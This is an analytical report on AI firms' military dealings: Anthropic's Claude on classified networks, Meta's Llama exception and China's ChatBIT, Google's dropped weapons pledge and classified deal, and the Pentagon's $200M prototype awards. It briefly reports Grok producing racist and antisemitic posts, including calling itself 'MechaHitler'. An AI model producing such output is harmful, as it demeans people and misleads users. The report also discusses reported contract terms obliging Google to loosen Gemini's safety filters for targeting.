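Most of what agencies do with Claude is secret, and the companies' descriptions are general. When Anthropic announced its Pentagon award in July 2025, it said that Palantir had integrated Claude into "mission workflows on classified networks". It also said that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose work includes nuclear deterrence, was extending access to Claude to more than 10,000 scientists, researchers and staff. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* cites a source who said that agencies used Claude for purposes including cybersecurity.

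By February 2026 Anthropic was describing a much larger role for Claude. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive said that the Pentagon and other national-security agencies were using Claude extensively for "mission-critical applications", including intelligence analysis and simulation, and that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Amodei was defending the company's loyalty during a dispute with the Pentagon, so he had good reason to stress how useful Claude was. The Pentagon had good reason to play it down, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting two days before the statement.

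The first report of Claude's use in a specific operation concerned the January 2026 US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. US forces used Claude through the partnership with Palantir, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Scientific American. Claude's role in the raid is not public. Directing forces on the ground would raise far more questions under Anthropic's terms than summarizing intelligence beforehand.

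According to the same report, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid, and the question caused alarm at the Pentagon. Anthropic denies that it meant to signal disapproval of any particular operation. The district court examined what appears to be the same episode and could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or ethics of using it, or something else. It found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop Claude's use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

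Later press accounts linked Claude to the identification of targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Amodei said he did not know whether the military had used Claude in a particular strike. His answer is consistent with the technical record, since Anthropic cannot see the prompts, although it could sound evasive from the head of a company selling to an army at war.

Identifying targets for an army would be hard to reconcile with the public usage policy of 2024, which prohibited battlefield management. It might still be allowed under the Pentagon's terms, which by 2026 had fewer restrictions. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare would not necessarily apply either if a system suggested targets and an officer approved them. An officer with an hour to check each target can do so much more carefully than one with ten seconds, but both could satisfy a rule that only prohibits full autonomy.

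### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's reasons for working with governments became more military over time. In 2024 it emphasized better public services, help with disasters and early warnings that give diplomacy a chance, and argued that a safe transition to advanced AI required working with governments. By 2026 Amodei was arguing that the United States and other democracies had to use AI to protect themselves and beat autocratic rivals, and called this a matter of "existential importance". The two arguments are compatible, but someone could accept the first because Claude might help prevent a war without agreeing to help fight one.

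The news account *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS* said AI vendors were seeking defense customers for "strategic and fiscal reasons" and cited an analysis that found a 1,200% jump in AI-related government contracts. Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of up to $40 billion. Amazon, by far its largest investor, would host Claude for the agencies through its cloud business. The partnership clearly served Anthropic's investor as well as its stated mission, though this doesn't prove that money drove the decision.

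In its own criticism, the forum post went further and argued that militaries already used AI to generate targets faster than people could, apparently with little oversight, and that Anthropic could not guarantee its model would stay out of such work. A written policy could not ensure this on hardware that the company neither controlled nor could inspect. Anthropic had promised to consider an agency's willingness to talk, but the post regarded that promise as lip service until the company had a proven way to act on it. Anthropic's evidence in court later confirmed the technical part of the post's objection almost word for word.

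The post also accused Anthropic of redefining safety to mean preventing AI from doing unintended harm while accepting the harm that customers intended. This fairly describes part of what changed, but it leaves out the two limits that Anthropic kept even though doing so hurt the company considerably. Anthropic defended its ban on lethal autonomous warfare mainly on the grounds that Claude was not reliable enough, which fits the accusation quite well. Its ban on mass surveillance of Americans fits less well. The company was partly worried that Claude might collect more than the user wanted, but it also objected to surveillance that a customer might fully intend, arguing that existing law did not account for what AI could do with so much information.

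Some critics wanted closer supervision, which the Pentagon was unlikely to accept. A supplier has to ask how the military uses its model to know whether anyone is following the rules, but when an Anthropic executive asked through Palantir, the Pentagon treated the question as a reason to distrust the company.

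## November 2024: Meta lets defense agencies use Llama

Meta kept its ban on military use but announced on November 4, 2024 that US defense agencies and their suppliers could use Llama anyway.

### The clause and the exception

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and, like the Llama 2 policy, for work under US arms-export rules. A separate entry prohibits weapon development.

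Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, announced the change in a blog post. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, wrote that Llama was now available to US government agencies, including those working on defense and national security, and to companies supporting them. He named 14 companies:

- defense contractors Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Leidos
- consultancies Booz Allen, Deloitte and Accenture Federal Services
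- data and AI firms Palantir, Scale AI, Databricks and Snowflake
- cloud and software suppliers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM

A Meta spokesperson said the company would also share Llama with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Private contractors in those countries also got access, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*.

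Clegg's post did not mention the acceptable use policy. Deccan Herald accurately described the move as an "exception" to it, since Meta did not change the policy's text. The policy for Llama 4, released in 2025 and archived by ScanCode LicenseDB, still has the military clause. Agencies can write to Meta to request a use the policy prohibits, and Meta considers requests case by case.

Anthropic had listed some uses that remained off limits to its government customers, but Clegg listed none. He wrote only that countries had a responsibility to use AI ethically and in line with international law. It is therefore unclear whether the exception lifted only the military clause or also the ban on weapon development, which matters for weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin and Anduril.

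### The first declared uses

Some of the uses Clegg described were close to office work. Oracle was building on Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents so technicians could diagnose faults faster and return aircraft to service. Lockheed Martin was using it to write code, analyze data and improve business processes. Lockheed Martin (2024) added that its engineers had built Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large amounts of data on the company's premises.

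Scale AI's work was plainly military. The company, in which Meta had invested, was fine-tuning Llama (training it further on specialized material) for national-security teams. Clegg gave planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities as examples. Planning operations clearly fell under Meta's ban, unlike summarizing a maintenance manual.

More than 40,000 Lockheed employees were already using LMText Navigator on the day of the announcement. Lockheed did not say when it added Llama, but the tool is unlikely to have gained that many users in a day, and Clegg wrote that Meta was pleased to "confirm" the arrangement. At least some of this work probably began while Meta's published rules still prohibited military use, either with private permission or because Meta and Lockheed regarded the tool as ordinary business software.

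### What permission means for a model anyone can download

A defense contractor could run Llama without Meta's help. An engineer could download the weights, copy them to a computer with no internet connection and fine-tune the model on secret documents. Meta cannot switch off a downloaded model, and it confirms in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it cannot see what goes into or comes out of one unless the user sends or publishes it.

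The exception mainly gave legal protection to organizations that take licences seriously. Lockheed's lawyers would have good reason to object to a product that depended on breaking a supplier's terms, and a cloud company would not want to advertise one to the Pentagon. The exception also let Meta work openly with military customers.

A foreign army that ignored the ban risked very little. In practice, the clause constrained American contractors more than it constrained the Chinese military, which is a fairly good argument for making an exception. Meta also gave up less than one might think from the announcement, because it had never been able to enforce the ban against anyone determined to break it.

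### ChatBIT

Three days before Clegg's post, Reuters had reported an example in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). The article described a paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had turned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters into ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering intelligence and informing operational decisions. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

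The ChatBIT team adapted Llama instead of training a model from scratch, and used only about 100,000 military dialogue records. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, explains low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains small additional matrices that adjust its answers. This takes far less computing power than retraining the whole model.

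Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called that "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, used to train most models. The comparison is misleading because Meta had already trained the base model on a huge amount of text, and the Chinese researchers only had to adapt it. This is why an open-weight model is useful to a military with a limited budget for AI.

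Pineau had stronger grounds for doubting ChatBIT's capabilities. ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, on two measures of how much a model's wording overlaps with a reference text. It also correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory when Vicuna got it wrong. A chatbot trained on military conversations should do better on military questions than one without that training, though Cheung took these results as signs of a powerful model. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers did not specify whether the army was using it.

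The base model was also old. Reuters and Cheung both call it Llama 2 but say it was released in early 2023, when Meta released the first Llama, so it may have been that older model.

Other Chinese research was more closely related to weapons. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defense conglomerate, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat. Cheung reports that this raised the system's reward scores, which measure how well its jamming strategies work, by roughly 25–31%. Researchers linked to Norinco, an arms maker under US sanctions, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces. Although these experiments were simulations, they were less like office work than most of the uses Clegg announced.

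Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta could do little else, and Cheung called such licence restrictions "paper tigers".

The Reuters report probably did not prompt the exception. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, pointed out that Meta could hardly have assembled so many partnerships in a couple of days. The number of users at Lockheed, 40,000, supports that view. Meyer also observed that ChatBIT used Llama in much the same way that Meta was now letting American contractors use it, but without Meta's permission.

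### Should American open models set the standard?

Clegg's main argument was about competition with China. He predicted that the world would settle on an open standard for AI models, as it had with Linux and Android, whether or not the United States took part. He expected infrastructure, manufacturing and finance to be built on that standard. Because China was investing heavily in its own open models, he argued, it was in America's interest for American models to become the standard, and using Llama for national security would help.

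That last step is the weakest, because a software developer in Brazil choosing between Llama and a Chinese model will probably compare quality, cost and licence terms. Lockheed's use of Llama seems unlikely to matter much to that choice, and it might put some people off. Llama had also passed 350 million downloads by August 2024, before Meta made the exception.

Meta responded to the ChatBIT story by calling the alleged role of one outdated model "irrelevant", saying that China was already investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States and was releasing its own open models just as fast. That is a reasonable answer about ChatBIT, but if the whole world builds on an American standard, the PLA can too. The advantage to the United States would have to come from shaping the standard, and Clegg did not explain how that would work when anyone can modify the model.

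There was also some doubt about whether Llama was open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of the term, had just published a definition of open source AI. Llama did not meet it because Meta withheld the training data and restricted how people could use the model, including through the military clause.

Clegg was right about Chinese competition. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu took a large share of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, while Llama stalled after Llama 4's poor reception in 2025. In April 2026 Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. If American open models were as important to national security as Clegg had argued, this was the wrong time to stop releasing them, but Meta evidently gave more weight to its commercial position.

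A desire to avoid regulation may explain more. Two people with knowledge of the company told Deccan Herald that executives feared governments would regulate open-source AI harshly, and that the Reuters report had heightened those fears. House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Michael McCaul was already citing the PLA's use of Llama as a reason for export controls. Congress would find it harder to restrict open models once the American military relied on them. Meyer thought reactions like McCaul's were clearly part of Meta's motive.

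This is some evidence that Meta wanted its defense work to help it avoid civilian rules, though it comes from unnamed sources and a columnist's judgment. It also suggests that Meta wanted to use open models' value to national security as an argument for keeping them legal for ordinary customers. An exemption for military uses would do little for a company that gives its model to everyone.

### More allies and a headset

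Meta extended Llama access in September 2025 to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union, according to *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025). It would consider adding more countries "in consultation with the US government". Days earlier, Meta had announced that Llama would be available across all US government agencies, according to MediaPost's *Meta Makes Its AI Models Available To US Military, Government Allies*.

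Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, repeated the argument about standards and gave a more practical reason for armies to want Llama. They can run it without sending sensitive data through an outside AI provider, train it on their own secret data, and install it on devices in the field. These advantages don't depend on which country's models the rest of the world adopts.

The extension to Europe contrasted with Meta's restrictions on civilian use there. Under its standard terms for several Llama versions, Meta does not license multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to companies or individuals based in the EU. Kaplan did not specify whether the German armed forces could use those models.

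Meta was by then working directly with the US Army's Combined Arms Support Command on a pilot project testing whether AI and augmented reality could speed up routine repairs.

In May 2025 Meta also announced plans to develop augmented- and virtual-reality headsets for soldiers with Anduril, which had teamed up with OpenAI on drone defenses five months earlier. Bort (2025), in *Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military*, linked the work to an Army contract that Anduril had taken over from Microsoft. Llama's usage policy did not apply, because Meta was now developing the product itself.

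The Army spent nearly $2 billion on Microsoft's goggles, but soldiers found them hard to wear and no better than their existing equipment. Seck (2026), in *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals*, reported that almost 10,000 sets would stay in storage. In September 2025, Anduril announced a $159 million award to develop prototypes for the successor program, which aims to combine night vision, augmented reality and AI. Terrill (October 2026), in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, described a pitch from Rivet, a competitor whose chief executive imagines soldiers directing AI agents that in turn direct robots and drones.

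### Meta's position in late 2026

Meta returned to open weights on August 10, 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a good personal computer. It also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model, in the following weeks. The same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay that largely revived Clegg's argument. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wanted American open models to be "the best globally" and asked Washington to remove obstacles to them, but opposed restricting access to foreign ones.

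Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not limit what people use the software for, so the model has no equivalent of Llama's military clause. Patience notes that the acceptable use annex is gone. The hosting company Baseten describes the model as subject to "its terms and usage policy", but the Apache licence contains no such policy. Under the licence, neither a defense contractor nor the PLA needs an exception to use Muse Glimmer, so Meta could no longer call the PLA's use unauthorized on the grounds it gave in 2024. The old clause remains on Meta's website for Llama 3.

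Meta now has to exercise most of its control before it publishes the weights. Zuckerberg gave the company's independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for model releases and check whether Meta follows them. Patience called this a meaningful concession from a company its founder controls, but pointed out that the directors had not yet used this power on a frontier model.

The Pentagon has bought more visibly from Meta's rivals. The contracts The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit are with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). In August 2026, Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on Genai.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). These deals are a poor guide to how much the military uses Llama, because an agency can download it for free or get it through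 a contractor.

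## February 2025: Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance

On February 4, 2025, three months after Meta made its exception for defense agencies, Google dropped the part of its AI principles that ruled out weapons and certain kinds of surveillance.

### The 2018 list

Google published its AI principles on June 7, 2018, six days after telling staff that it would leave Project Maven. Coldewey (2018), in *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons*, quoted Pichai as calling them "concrete standards" that would govern the company's research, products and business decisions. After seven general objectives came a section headed "AI applications we will not pursue", in which Google promised not to "design or deploy" AI in four areas:

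1. technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
2. weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
3. surveillance tools that collect or use information in breach of "internationally accepted norms"
4. technologies meant for ends that conflict with generally recognized principles of human rights and international law

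The entry on overall harm allowed Google to proceed despite a material risk if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The entries on weapons, surveillance and international law had no such exception, but Google would decide what their terms meant. For example, it did not name the surveillance norms it had in mind.

The list did not ban military customers, and directly below it Google promised to continue working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Some critics already thought the principles were too weak. *Google's new principles on AI need to be better*, published in The Conversation, objected that they included no independent oversight and no way for people harmed by Google's AI to bring a claim.

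### Cloud work under the pledge

Google's pledge allowed it to sell cloud services to military customers. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military and to major weapons manufacturers. The Intercept was already reporting on Nimbus in 2022, more than two years before Google dropped the pledge.

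Google could reconcile such a contract with the 2018 text by arguing that the principal purpose of a general image-recognition service is to recognize images, whoever rents it. The principles supported this argument, since Google promised to consider whether it was providing general-purpose tools or developing custom ones. The argument is weaker for the word "implementation", because if an army uses the service mainly to find people to attack, the tool's principal implementation arguably does facilitate injury. But the pledge did not require Google to find out what its cloud customers were doing.

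In practice, the pledge mainly limited what Google would custom-build for customers. It would have stopped Google from designing a missile's guidance system, but probably not from renting computing power and AI tools to the missile's manufacturer.

### From excluded categories to case-by-case judgment

The replacement text, *Our AI Principles*, has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It has no list of excluded applications and does not mention weapons or surveillance. Google promises to pursue work whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" and to use "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

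Much of this was already in the 2018 principles, in which Google promised "appropriate human direction and control" and a similar weighing of benefits against risks. But Google no longer rules out any category of work in advance.

The 2018 pledge required Google to refuse if an army asked it to build software that picks out people for drone strikes, whatever the benefits, because the software's principal purpose would be to facilitate injury. Under the 2025 principles, Google can weigh the soldiers' lives the software might save against the risk of striking the wrong people, and then accept or refuse. This approach has some advantages. For example, the old pledge arguably excluded interceptors that destroy incoming missiles over a city, because they are weapons, even though they protect people.

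Google also weakened its human-rights commitment. In 2018 it promised not to build technology whose purpose violated human rights, but now it promises procedures meant to align its work with them. The same clause also lists users' goals and does not specify which takes priority if an army's goals conflict with human rights.

An outsider can check much less under the new text. Under the old pledge, a journalist who obtained a contract for a targeting system only had to show what the system was for. Now the journalist would also need Google's estimates of the benefits and risks, and even then could only argue that Google had judged badly. (Uses of Google's cloud services were hard to check under either text.)

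According to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), executives with expertise in responsible AI review test results, remaining risks and safeguards before deciding on a launch. Google also publishes technical reports and model cards, which summarize a model's intended uses and limitations. These documents help readers judge a model like Gemini, but they do not explain why Google accepted a particular military customer.

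### Google's reasons and the objections

Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They argued that AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. Since 2018, the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democracies had published frameworks that companies could follow. Hassabis and Manyika also cited a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They said companies and governments that shared these values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

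The argument about general-purpose technology explains little, because the "principal purpose" test already let Google sell general-purpose tools to armies. The newer frameworks do not replace the dropped pledge. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology framework on which Google bases its progress report is a voluntary guide to managing risk and does not specify which weapons a company should refuse to build.

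The argument about democracies is better, at least as a reason to allow work on weapons. If democratic countries need AI to defend themselves, a leading AI company makes that harder by refusing to help. But the argument doesn't justify dropping the exclusion on surveillance, which covered only surveillance that violated international norms. A company that wants democracies to lead because they respect human rights seems to have good reason to keep that exclusion. Google may have found the norms too vague to apply, but Hassabis and Manyika did not argue this, and their post mentioned neither surveillance nor weapons.

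Google was somewhat more open than OpenAI had been a year earlier. It announced that it was changing its principles and left the 2018 post online with a notice of the update. But readers had to compare the two texts to find out what Google had removed.

Amnesty International immediately criticized the decision in *Google's shameful decision to reverse its ban on AI for weapons* (2025), calling for binding regulation and warning against relying on the "facade of self-regulation". It also pointed to its research on facial recognition, which had found that the technology amplified racially discriminatory policing and threatened the right to protest. Google needed no one's permission to withdraw its pledge, which supports Amnesty's case for binding regulation.

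NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new wording an "almost meaningless reference to human rights". That fairly describes the text, but Google's internal reviews do sometimes lead it to refuse work. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. The withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

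The 2018 pledge would probably have kept Google out of the challenge. Google entered under the new principles and then left, and the public learned of this only in late April.

### Gemini on the Pentagon's networks

On May 28, 2025, less than four months after changing its principles, Google announced that its Distributed Cloud and a version of its hardware that is cut off from the internet were authorized at IL6, the level for Secret information. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), Google said customers could use Gemini at both the IL6 and Top Secret tiers. Google could offer its own accredited environment, while Anthropic had relied on Palantir's.

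The first widespread military use of Gemini was on unclassified systems. The Pentagon launched Genai.mil in December 2025 with Gemini as its model. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported that the platform had 1.5 million daily users by mid-June, up from 80,000 at launch.

The 1.5 million figure probably counts everyone who had tried the platform, not daily users. In a July letter to the defense secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted Pentagon figures from May, apparently for the same platform, showing that more than 1.3 million people had entered "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. Even 90 million prompts would be only about 70 per person, or less than one per working day. That is still a lot of people, and Gemini had been on Genai.mil for almost nine months by the time Grok and ChatGPT joined it.

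Google probably could have supplied Genai.mil under its old pledge. Using Gemini to draft a military training schedule, for example, is the kind of work Google specifically promised to support in 2018. The classified agreement Google signed the spring after Genai.mil launched is harder to reconcile with the pledge.

### The classified agreement of April 2026

Google amended its Pentagon contract on April 27, 2026 to allow classified use of its models, despite a letter from more than 600 employees urging Pichai to refuse. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that the amendment gave the Pentagon access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Google described the deal as an extension of a November agreement.

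Neither party has published the contract. Most of what is known about its terms comes from The Information, which relied on one person familiar with the deal, and Reuters could not verify the report. There is better evidence for the broad permission at the center of the agreement, because a Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). Google's statement to the newspaper did not address the reported terms on vetoes and safety filters.

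| Subject | 2018 pledge | 2025 principles | Classified agreement, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | None, nor other technology mainly meant to injure people | Not mentioned | "Should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | Not mentioned | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, with the same qualification |
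| Legal standard | No technology whose purpose violates international law or human rights | Procedures to align work with international law and human rights | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Who decides | Google | Google | The government; Google cannot veto its lawful operational decisions |

The limits in the agreement may not be enforceable. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that "should not be used for" has no legal weight. The phrase signals that Google would not welcome such a use, but the Pentagon could go ahead without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to be involved between the identification of a target and the order to fire.

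The final phrase of the sentence on surveillance, "without appropriate human oversight and control", could apply to the whole sentence. On that reading, even mass surveillance of Americans is acceptable if officials supervise it properly. The sentence also leaves out surveillance abroad. In 2018 Google tied its promise to international norms, which protected foreigners as much as Americans.

The agreement also covers safety filters. If Gemini refused a lawful request to rank possible targets, Google would apparently have to help remove the obstacle. Bullock interpreted the terms this way in an interview with Nolan, and contrasted them with OpenAI's contract, which seemed to guarantee that the government would not use the company's models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. OpenAI has also said that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress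 stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, judged Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. The comparison is provisional because OpenAI has released only part of its contract, and the rest might undermine its assurances.

Google defends the arrangement as providing access to its commercial models under "industry-standard practices and terms". It says it supports work such as logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defense of critical infrastructure. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run inside a drone. That makes some autonomous weapons unlikely for now, but a model can select targets from a server far from the battlefield.

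Signing the agreement would not automatically have broken the 2018 pledge, since Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure people. That argument, which also applied to Project Nimbus, becomes much weaker if Google changes Gemini's filters so that a military customer can use it for targeting, because Google would then be adapting the product for that use. Under the reported terms, Google has promised to help make such changes on request. The 2018 pledge gave Google's employees and outside critics a clear ground for objecting to requests of this kind.

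Outsiders have little chance of finding out whether this has happened. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that on May 1 the Pentagon named Google among the companies whose technology it would use on classified networks, then added Oracle a few hours later, bringing the total to eight. Warren complained that, despite earlier requests from Congress, the department had revealed almost nothing about these contracts except that they permitted "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of each contract.

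The contract papers that The Intercept obtained by suing the government don't settle the matter either. OpenAI's February 2026 amendment has a section on "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely, and Biddle found no equivalent in the papers on Google. But the government had not yet handed over Google's contract for classified networks, and that contract may contain one.

Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its usage policies and AI principles. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that the company's oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for military and classified work. Alex Turner, another researcher who left, reports in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted Google's AI principles "haven't changed". Their wording has not changed since February 2025. Whether the classified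 agreement complies with them depends on how Google weighed the benefits against the risks, and Google has not published that assessment.

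## Mid-2025: What the Pentagon's contracts with four labs contain

On July 14, 2025, five months after Google dropped its pledge on weapons, the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for AI prototypes. OpenAI had won a matching contract on June 16. The public knew little about the terms until September 2026, when The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents it had obtained by suing the government.

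### The four awards

The buyer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is responsible for speeding up the Pentagon's use of AI. According to its announcement, *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), the labs would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. The announcement did not specify any missions.

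The U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) describes OpenAI's task as building prototypes for national-security problems in "both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the department's business functions. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) uses almost the same sentence for the other three companies. In its own announcement, OpenAI instead emphasized administrative work and cyber defense, and added that all uses had to comply with its usage policies.

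All four awards are prototype agreements, which fall outside the normal procurement rules. The Pentagon's AI office issued them under its own authority and presented this as proof that the department could buy technology quickly.

The July announcement almost certainly included OpenAI's June award. The notices list only one contract for OpenAI, and its reference number comes immediately before those of the other three. Press accounts differ on the dates and number of contracts. Biddle dates all four to July. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* describes OpenAI's June award as a "similar contract", which makes it look as if OpenAI won two.

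The notices gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date for all four. But Anthropic said its agreement would last two years, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, an entry in an online database of federal contracts, lists July 2027 as its end date. OpenAI's agreement was originally due to end in June 2026, but the parties later extended it by a year, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*. At the time of the award, Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted OpenAI's short schedule with other large Pentagon technology contracts, which often spread their headline sums over many years, but the extension weakens that contrast.

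### xAI becomes a defense supplier

The other three labs had all loosened their rules on military or intelligence work before they won these contracts. xAI, which was two years old, had no such history and had released Grok-1 without a usage policy.

The fourth recipient in the July notice is AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company. The Pentagon's AI office named xAI as the fourth lab the same day, so xAI almost certainly signed through AIQ Phase. The notice does not mention "xAI" or "Grok".

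xAI announced a product line for government customers, Grok for Government, along with the contract. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported that every federal department, agency and office could now buy xAI's products. They could do so through the General Services Administration's schedule, a catalogue of approved suppliers for the whole federal government.

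Shortly before the award, Grok produced a stream of racist and antisemitic comments after an update, and in one of them it called itself "MechaHitler". Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, pointed out that Musk had also just spent months cutting other companies' government work from inside the White House.

Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Pentagon about the award that September. Her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025) describes her concerns about Grok's misinformation and offensive posts, xAI's access to sensitive government data, and the possibility that Musk had improperly benefited from his time in government.

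There is some evidence against favoritism. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that Musk and President Trump had fallen out publicly by the time of the award, and that Trump had threatened to cancel contracts with Musk's companies. xAI got the same ceiling and initial sum as its three rivals, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* lists the AIQ Phase agreement as openly competed. But none of this addresses Warren's concern about Grok itself, because equal terms do not show that the Pentagon had tested the model or found it as reliable as the others.

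xAI's later progress was slower than planned. In December 2025 the Pentagon intended to put Grok on Genai.mil early the next year, according to Ashraf (2025), in *Pentagon Taps Elon Musk’s xAI To Power Military AI Platform*, but Grok did not join until August 2026. By then xAI had become part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which was already a major military supplier.

### Ceilings and money committed

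The $200 million figure is a ceiling, the most the Pentagon can pay under each agreement. At signing, the Pentagon legally committed to pay each lab $1,999,998, or about 1% of the ceiling. Contract notices call this committed money "obligated" funds. Together, the four awards had ceilings totaling $800 million and commitments of just under $8 million.

Gaps like this are common in defense contracting, as other awards in the same two notices show.

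| Award | Stated value | Committed at signing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AI prototypes | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 1% |
| Borsight, new avionics for training aircraft | $2.18 billion | $8.8 million | 0.4% |
| Alutiiq, maintenance at an Air Force base | $464 million | $15,000 | 0.003% |
| Conrad Shipyard, one more support vessel | $28.3 million | $28.3 million | 100% |

The Navy committed the full amount to the shipyard because it had placed a firm order for one vessel at a known price. The Air Force will order maintenance over six years and can commit the money as it places orders. The AI awards are closer to the maintenance contract but less certain, because nobody knew whether the prototypes would be worth buying more of.

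By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon's total commitment to OpenAI's agreement had risen by only one dollar, to $1,999,999, according to HigherGov's database. The agreement was already nine months old, and the parties had amended it to cover classified networks.

OpenAI may have earned more than $2 million from the military, because public databases can lag behind events or leave out classified spending, and agencies can also buy a lab's models through other contracts. For example, US Cyber Command gave OpenAI a one-year award in October 2025 for "AI platform training" and committed $3.5 million at once, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That was more than the Pentagon had committed under the $200 million agreement.

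Poulson's *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* describes the contract as OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government and notes that Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI board member, used to lead Cyber Command. That connection is weak evidence that Nakasone influenced the award, and the database lists the contract as openly competed.

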